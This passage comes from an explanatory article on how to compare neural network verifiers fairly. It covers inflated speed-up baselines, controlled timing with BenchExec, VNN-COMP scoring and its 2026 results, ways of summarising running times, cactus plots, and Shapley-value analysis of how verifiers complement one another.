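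The CNN-Cert paper's own sparse version of Fast-Lin was slower than the ordinary version on the two-layer network. CNN-Cert's 25-fold speed-up over the sparse version therefore mostly reflects a poor choice of baseline for that network. If CNN-Cert is compared with the faster version of Fast-Lin for each network, its best speed-up on the two-layer network falls to about 14-fold.

A baseline written by the same team can still be useful if it isolates one change. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) introduces ABONN, which changes the order in which a verifier explores subproblems but keeps the bounding methods and neuron-selection rule of its baseline, a simple breadth-first search. The speed-up therefore measures the effect of the new order, not an advantage over the best available verifier. The experiments also include α,β-CROWN, but the paper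 calculates ABONN's speed-up on individual questions only against the simple baseline.

A speed-up is suspect if it is measured against a program labelled "naive" or "our implementation" and no time is given for the original. Before using a reimplementation, researchers can run it on a network from the original paper to check whether it reproduces the published bounds in a similar time. If the original can run on even one of the new networks, they can time both versions on that network to measure how much slower the reimplementation is.

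### Headline speed-ups

Boopathy and colleagues' abstract reports speed-ups of up to 17 times over Fast-Lin, 11 times over CROWN and 366 times over Dual-LP. Each figure is the largest in its column, and the one for CROWN is the 11.4 in the table above.

The figure of 17 comes from the three-layer MNIST network with five filters, for the ℓ1 norm, where Fast-Lin took 4.43 seconds and CNN-Cert took 0.26. Across the tables' 39 comparisons with full-matrix Fast-Lin, which cover 13 networks and three norms, the speed-ups range from 3.4 to 17.2, with a median of 7.2. In the row with the 17.2 speed-up, the speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin is 9.6. As an earlier section showed, CNN-Cert's advantage also shrinks on larger networks.

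The figure of 366 comes from the four-layer network and the ℓ∞ norm. This column has only three values, all from that network, because Dual-LP was too slow for the larger networks in the main comparison. The other two values are 270 and 265. The ℓ∞ value is higher because Dual-LP took 853 seconds for that norm, compared with about 230 seconds for each of the other two norms.

This is also the row where CNN-Cert's time seems to include compilation. Without compilation, the speed-up would be about 980. The headline speed-up is therefore too low for this row, though it is still higher than the typical result. Neither figure is much evidence of the speed-up on other networks.

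Newer papers report their results in the same way. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Fukuda and Zhang, 2025) reports speed-ups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 75 times on CIFAR-10, in experiments covering 690 questions on five networks. The maximum can come from a single question where the older method happened to search in a bad order, so the full distribution of speed-ups is more informative.

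### Controlled measurement with BenchExec

Researchers in software verification face many of the same problems when they compare programs that look for bugs or prove their absence. Their annual competition, SV-COMP, uses BenchExec, an open-source measurement tool for Linux. BenchExec starts each program and measures it from outside, so it can treat programs in different languages alike. For each run, it does the following:

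1. It puts the program in a control group, a Linux feature that tracks the CPU time and memory of a process and every process it starts. A simpler timer can miss helper processes.
2. It assigns the program fixed processor cores and a memory limit. Parallel runs get separate cores, and BenchExec avoids giving two runs the two virtual halves of one physical core.
3. It runs the program in a container, which isolates it from other processes and can discard any files it writes. Later runs then can't benefit from files that an earlier run left behind.
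4. It stops the program and all its helpers at the time or memory limit.
5. It records the time, memory use and outcome, along with details of the machine and settings.

The third step, for verifiers that compile code, is to delete any saved compiled functions before each run. Numba can save these functions on disk, so a second run may start faster than the first. Deleting them makes every run do the same start-up work, and the researcher can time that work separately.

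Even under BenchExec, programs on separate cores share memory bandwidth and may slow one another down, so the safest option is to run one at a time. Control groups don't count computing time on a GPU. A GPU verifier can use little CPU time while keeping the GPU fully busy, so a comparison needs wall-clock time, exclusive use of the GPU and a separate record of GPU memory.

Repeated runs are still necessary. Fast-Lin's unusually slow 112-second result on the eight-layer MNIST network raised CNN-Cert's reported speed-up to 8.8. With Fast-Lin's time for either of the other norms, the speed-up would have been about 3.6. Running each program three or more times would show whether the slow time was an accident, and alternating between the programs would keep a temporary slowdown of the machine from affecting only one of them.

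### Checklist

Before running a comparison:

- Check that both programs load the same network and give the same outputs on a few unchanged images.
- Fix the images, pixel scaling, norm, ε, target classes, task and time limit.
- Use the same relaxation and source of intermediate bounds, or plan to report the number of proofs or the certified radius beside every time.
- Choose the machine and number of threads, and decide whether the wait for one answer or the time for a whole set matters more.
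- Set the numerical precision and note which programs guard against rounding errors.
- Give both programs the same tuning budget, and keep the test questions separate from those used for tuning.
- Use the original developers' code where possible, and record the exact release. Test any reimplementation against published results.

During the runs:

- Time one warm-up image separately, including loading and compilation.
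- Record the batch size, and wait for the GPU to finish before reading the timer.
- Limit and measure each process together with its helpers, and alternate repeated runs of the two programs.
- Save every answer, counterexample and final bound as well as the time.

Before accepting a speed-up:

- Investigate contradictory answers and any certified radius larger than a successful attack.
- Look for a slow first row, a norm that takes unusually long, or GPU times that don't grow with the network.
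- Find the row behind any "up to" figure and compare it with the other rows.
- Recalculate the speed-up against the fastest available version of the baseline.

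## How the annual competition scores speed and how to summarise times

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs many verifiers on the same questions under the same rules, which avoids several of the problems described in the previous section. It has taken place every year since 2020. The main track of the 2026 edition ran 13 verifiers on 3,373 questions grouped into 24 benchmarks, according to Ladner and colleagues. The competition ranks verifiers by how many questions they answer within a time limit, not by speed. A correct answer earns the same points whether it takes one second or a hundred.

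### The rules

Every network comes as an ONNX file, a format that most machine learning frameworks can export. Every property comes in VNN-LIB, a language for stating constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. The organisers run all the tools on rented Amazon Web Services (AWS) machines, and each team chooses one of three machines meant to cost the same:

- 64 virtual processor cores and no GPU
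- 32 virtual cores and an A10G GPU
- 8 virtual cores and a V100 GPU

The tools receive one question at a time, so a CPU verifier that can use only one core per question gains nothing from the machine's other 63 cores.

Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits. These range from 20 seconds per question for safenlp, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, to several minutes for some image networks. The rules cap the sum of the limits at six hours per benchmark, although the published totals for two benchmarks are 11.5 and 15 hours. Each verifier's developers configure it themselves.

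A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gets nothing for a timeout, crash or "unknown". The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up each tool's scores across the 24 benchmarks.

One wrong answer therefore cancels the points from 15 correct ones. On soundnessbench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one, for 440 points. Vibecheck won with 530 points, from 53 correct answers and no wrong ones.

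The rescaling also makes each question in a small benchmark worth more. One question in the 12-question cersyve benchmark is worth about 8.3 points in the final score, compared with 0.09 for one of safenlp's 1,080 questions.

If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers check it by running the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. Since 2026, the counterexample's input has to satisfy the property's constraints exactly. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers don't penalise other tools for answering "proved".

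The competition has no similar check on proofs, so a false "proved" is penalised only if some tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. It can answer "proved" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation, and its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox still got the full 100 points on two benchmarks. Its running times for "proved" answers do not measure the time needed to produce a proof.

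### The end of the time bonus

Earlier editions gave extra points for speed. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) state in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that there was no time bonus that year, "as opposed to previous years". Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) use the same phrase in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, although the previous year had no bonus either. The organisers evidently reuse the text of the rules, so the bonus may have ended before 2024. Both reports also describe the penalty for wrong answers as "increased compared to 2022", which would fit rules first written for 2023.

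Neither report gives a reason for dropping the bonus. One possible reason is that the fastest tool may be ahead by only a fraction of a second on easy questions, and a gap that small is hard to measure fairly across different machines and start-up times.

Without a bonus for speed, developers have little reason to shorten a run that already fits within the time limit. On the first question of acasxu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, nnenum took 0.99 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 2.37 and NNV took 98.3, but all three earned 10 points. With different settings, some of the tools might therefore run faster than their published times.

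### Scores and start-up overheads

The table gives the main-track results for all 13 tools. "Wrong" includes answers with a missing or invalid counterexample.

| Tool | Score | Solved | Wrong | Start-up overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 5.6 s |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | 1.7 s |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 7.5 s |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | 3.2 s |
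| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | 8.2 s |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | 1.0 s |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 | 2.9 s |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 | 4.1 s |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 | 3.6 s |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 | 10.9 s |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 | 0.9 s |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 | 7.4 s |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | 2.7 s |

α,β-CROWN gained 38.9 points of its 65.4-point lead on a single benchmark, traffic sign recognition, where it found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. If NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers had counted as "unknown" instead of being penalised, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT. Agate scored zero because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid, so its score is a poor measure of its method.

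The organisers measure each tool's start-up overhead by running it on trivial networks and taking its shortest time over all questions. They use the result to adjust the tool's time limits. Without this adjustment, ACT would spend more than half of safenlp's 20-second limit on starting up.

The overheads would make a naive comparison of sub-second tasks misleading. Suppose two verifiers need 0.05 and 0.5 seconds for a calculation and both take 5.6 seconds to start. Their total times are 5.65 and 6.1 seconds, so a tenfold difference in calculation time becomes an 8% difference in total time.

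Differences in overhead can change which tool is faster. The published times for individual questions are often shorter than the tool's overhead, so the organisers seem to have subtracted it already. On one acasxu question with a counterexample, α,β-CROWN took 0.33 seconds and nnenum took 1.17, so α,β-CROWN was 3.5 times faster. Adding the overheads back gives 5.93 and 2.07 seconds, which makes α,β-CROWN 2.9 times slower.

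Subtracting the start-up time doesn't solve the problem completely. If α,β-CROWN's start-up time varies by 0.1 seconds from run to run, a corrected time of 0.33 seconds could be off by about a third. The correction also misses any fixed step that a trivial network doesn't trigger. Compilation of the kind that probably slowed CNN-Cert's first run might be one such step. NeuralSAT took between 11 and 12 seconds on most of the acasxu questions where the property holds, even though their difficulty for other tools varied widely. This suggests a fixed delay on top of the measured 3.2 seconds.

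Loading the program once for many questions would avoid most of the overhead, and Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future competitions.

### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines mixed-integer programming, several methods for bounding a network, an α-CROWN-style search for good slopes and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a GPU. It gave no wrong answers and came second to a tool that many researchers have developed over several years.

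The result matters for the previous section's advice on baselines, because coding agents may make it easier to write a fast reimplementation. Vibecheck is only partial evidence of this, because its developers were already experts. They also work on nnenum, which came eleventh, but the difference between the two scores doesn't show how much the coding agent helped, because nnenum ran without a GPU and supported far fewer of the benchmarks.

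### SuperSimple

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered SuperSimple as a deliberately minimal baseline. It first looks for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that changes the input in small steps towards a violation. If the attack fails, it tries to prove the property with CROWN and then with α-CROWN, both from the auto_LiRPA library. If neither bound is tight enough, it returns "unknown" without trying branch and bound.

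The tool has three purposes. It gives non-experts an idea of what they can verify with simple methods and modest hardware. It can expose unnecessary overhead or poor settings in a more complex verifier that takes longer to reach the same answer. It also identifies benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish modern verifiers.

In 2026, SuperSimple solved 46% of the questions. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN (1,007) but only 27% as many proofs (544 compared with 1,982), so most of the difference between simple and advanced tools was in the proofs. An average time over all questions therefore partly measures how quickly an attack succeeds. On malbeware, a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 questions, so the number solved can hardly distinguish the better tools there.

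### Questions chosen by one verifier's running time

Kaulen also proposed a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training. Its six convolutional networks had training designed to make them provably robust. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with its standard settings and a limit of 1,000 seconds. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, or about 5%. He then sorted the questions by α,β-CROWN's running time and drew a fixed number from each group:

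| α,β-CROWN's earlier time | Questions per network | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 s | 2 | 12 |
| 10 to 100 s | 2 | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 s | 3 | 18 |
| Timeout | 3 | 18 |

This gives a good spread of difficulty, but it can bias a comparison in both directions. The 18 timeouts count against α,β-CROWN. They make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original questions, and another verifier may solve some of them easily. In the competition, Vibecheck took 4.2 seconds to find a counterexample for one benchmark question that no other tool solved.

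The other 42 questions favour α,β-CROWN, because it had already solved them all within 1,000 seconds, while no other verifier was guaranteed to solve them. Only the 18 timeouts could include a question that another verifier can solve but α,β-CROWN can't.

The net effect on the ranking is unclear. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 questions, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. The effect on α,β-CROWN's success rate is clearer, as it solved 63% of the benchmark but 95% of the full set in the earlier runs, although the time limits and possibly the settings differed.

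Grouping questions by α,β-CROWN's running times also biases the comparison. Some questions are in the slowest groups because α,β-CROWN happened to search in a bad order, not because they are hard for every method. Another verifier will tend to look faster than α,β-CROWN on those questions, even if the two are equally fast overall. Choosing questions at random, or grouping them by the times of several verifiers, would reduce this effect. A researcher who keeps the groups can also weight each one by its share of the full test set.

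The proposers of cifar100 and tinyimagenet also removed images that plain CROWN could verify, which helps explain why SuperSimple proved none in either benchmark. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks, and the participating teams vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. A verifier's score partly reflects how similar the benchmarks are to the problems its developers work on, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

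### Four ways to summarise the same times

Suppose two tools attempt five questions with a limit of 100 seconds. The ten running times are invented:

| Question | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 40 s |
| 2 | 2 s | 45 s |
| 3 | 3 s | 50 s |
| 4 | timeout | 55 s |
| 5 | timeout | 60 s |

The choice of summary decides which tool looks better:

| Summary | Tool A | Tool B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
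| Mean, counting a timeout as 100 s | 41.2 s | 50 s | A |
| Median | 3 s | 50 s | A |
| Penalised average, counting a timeout as 200 s | 81.2 s | 50 s | B |
| Number solved | 3 | 5 | B |

Tool A's mean in the first row is a lower bound, because its two unfinished runs would have taken longer than 100 seconds. The mean also depends on the limit. If the limit were 200 seconds and Tool A still failed on questions 4 and 5, its mean would rise to 81.2 seconds and Tool B would win. Leaving out the timeouts is worse, because Tool A's mean would then be 2 seconds, lowered by its failures on the hard questions.

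The median time doesn't depend on how one counts timeouts, as long as the tool solves more than half of the questions. It also doesn't reflect how long the slowest questions take. In the GPUPoly results, some questions took hundreds of times longer than the median.

A penalised average counts each timeout as a multiple of the time limit, usually two or ten. This combines speed and the number of questions solved in one figure, but the multiple is arbitrary. The number solved has a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that Tool A was 17 to 40 times faster on the questions both tools solved.

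The best way to use the two tools, which no summary in the table shows, is to run Tool A for three seconds and then switch to Tool B. This would solve all five questions in an average of 25.4 seconds, about half of Tool B's time.

### Reading a cactus plot

A cactus plot shows how many questions a tool solves within any given time limit. It plots the times of the solved questions from fastest to slowest, with the fastest at position 1, the second fastest at position 2 and so on. The horizontal axis is therefore the number of questions solved, and the vertical axis is the time, often on a logarithmic scale. Timeouts don't appear, so the curve stops at the total number solved.

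Tool A's curve passes through 1, 2 and 3 seconds and stops at three questions. Tool B's curve starts at 40 seconds and reaches five questions at 60 seconds. A reader can compare the tools at a given time limit by drawing a horizontal line at that height and seeing how far right each curve gets below it. At 10 seconds, Tool A has solved three questions and Tool B none. From 55 seconds onwards, Tool B has solved more. A curve that is lower and extends further to the right is better.

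Sorting the times removes any record of which question each belongs to. A Tool C that solved questions 3, 4 and 5 in 1, 2 and 3 seconds and timed out on the first two would have the same curve as Tool A. But A and C together would solve all five questions, two more than A solves alone. Two curves at the same height also don't show that the tools took the same time on any particular question.

A scatter plot keeps this information. Each point represents one question, with one tool's time on each axis. Points on the diagonal are ties, and timeouts lie along the edges at the time limit. But each plot compares only two tools, so comparing all pairs of eight tools would take 28 plots.

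### Do the leading verifiers solve the same questions?

König, Bosman and colleagues studied this for robustness questions about images in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024). The study is also a chapter of König's thesis, whose results the previous section used for its advice on averages. It covered eight verifiers, five for CPUs and three for GPUs. Each either had reached the top five in the 2021 or 2022 competition or worked with DNNV, a program that converts questions into the formats of different verifiers.

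The 79 networks came from earlier papers and public repositories, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. The main analysis used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.012, and another used nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04. Each question had a time limit of 3,600 seconds. CPU verifiers ran on one core with 3 gigabytes of memory, and GPU verifiers ran on a GTX 1080 Ti. The experiments took about 16 CPU years and one GPU year.

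To measure how much each verifier adds to the others, the researchers used two quantities. Let s(V) be the number of questions that at least one verifier in a set V solves. The marginal contribution of a verifier v is

s(V) − s(V without v),

the number of questions that only v solves. In the five-question example with Tools A and B, B's marginal contribution is 2 and A's is 0.

Marginal contribution can be misleading when two verifiers are similar. If a copy of Tool B joins the set, both copies have a marginal contribution of zero, although each solves every question. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this. It is the number of new questions a verifier adds when the verifiers join the set one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Without the copy, if A joins first, it adds three questions and B adds two. If B joins first, it adds five and A adds none. The Shapley values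 are therefore 1.5 for A and 3.5 for B.

Splitting one point per question equally among the verifiers that solve it gives the Shapley values directly for this kind of score. With two copies of B, Tool A gets one point and each copy gets two. The values always add up to the number of questions that the verifiers solve between them.

The next table gives König's results for the CPU verifiers on the MNIST networks with ReLUs. The average times cover the 1,913 questions that at least one of them solved, with each failure counted as 3,600 seconds.

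| Verifier | Solved | Average time | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 263 s | 16 | 618 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 389 s | 18 | 600 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 1,801 s | 20 | 312 |
| Neurify | 871 | 1,964 s | 26 | 265 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 3,241 s | 23 | 118 |

VeriNet solved the most questions but had the smallest marginal contribution, because other verifiers could solve nearly everything it could. The largest marginal contribution was Neurify's, although it solved less than half as many questions as VeriNet. Every verifier solved some questions that the other four could not.

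The average times mostly reflect failures. Neurify failed on 1,042 of the 1,913 questions, and counting each failure as 3,600 seconds contributes about 1,961 seconds to its average of 1,964. On the questions it solved, it averaged roughly 7 seconds, compared with about 52 for VeriNet, although the two averages cover different questions. König notes that most of Neurify's failures came from networks whose image format it couldn't read, so its overall average mainly reflects file compatibility.

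The same problem affects the GPU results. α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 of the 2,308 MNIST questions that at least one GPU verifier could solve. Its average time over all 2,308 was 96 seconds, of which the 61 failures account for about 95.

In a separate analysis, the researchers compared CPU and GPU verifiers at equal cost. They used cloud prices to divide the GPU time limit by 46.9, reducing it to about 77 seconds. α,β-CROWN then solved 2,245 questions, only two fewer than before. By the same method of counting, its average time would fall from 96 seconds to about 3. A reader who saw only the averages might conclude that the verifier had become 30 times faster.

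König concludes that the leading verifiers strongly complement one another, so no single one represents the state of the art. A direct test is to run two verifiers for 1,800 seconds each instead of one for 3,600. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 questions, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone. These gains of 1% and 5% for the same total computing time are useful but modest.

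Part of the benefit comes from software support, not from differences between algorithms. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the CPU verifiers mostly failed with errors related to the network's structure, or with undefined errors. BaDNB solved 250 CIFAR-10 questions that neither of the other two GPU verifiers solved, but those two returned errors on many of the questions they missed. A better file converter might remove some of this advantage.

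The ranking also depended on the radius. Marabou did poorly on MNIST at small radii but matched or beat the other CPU verifiers at large ones. Over all nine radii, it solved 784 questions that no other CPU verifier solved, the largest marginal contribution of the five.

König also applied the two measures to the 2022 competition and found much less variety among the GPU verifiers. α,β-CROWN dominated, and neither of the other two had a marginal contribution above zero in any category. But only the CPU verifier Marabou solved 36 of the questions about convolutional and residual networks, more than the 15 that only α,β-CROWN solved. König attributes the difference from the main study mostly to the competition's smaller range of networks, 17 for local robustness compared with 79. The competition's tools were also tuned, unlike the study's. A verifier's dominance in the competition is therefore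 weak evidence that it will be the best choice for a new network when used without tuning.
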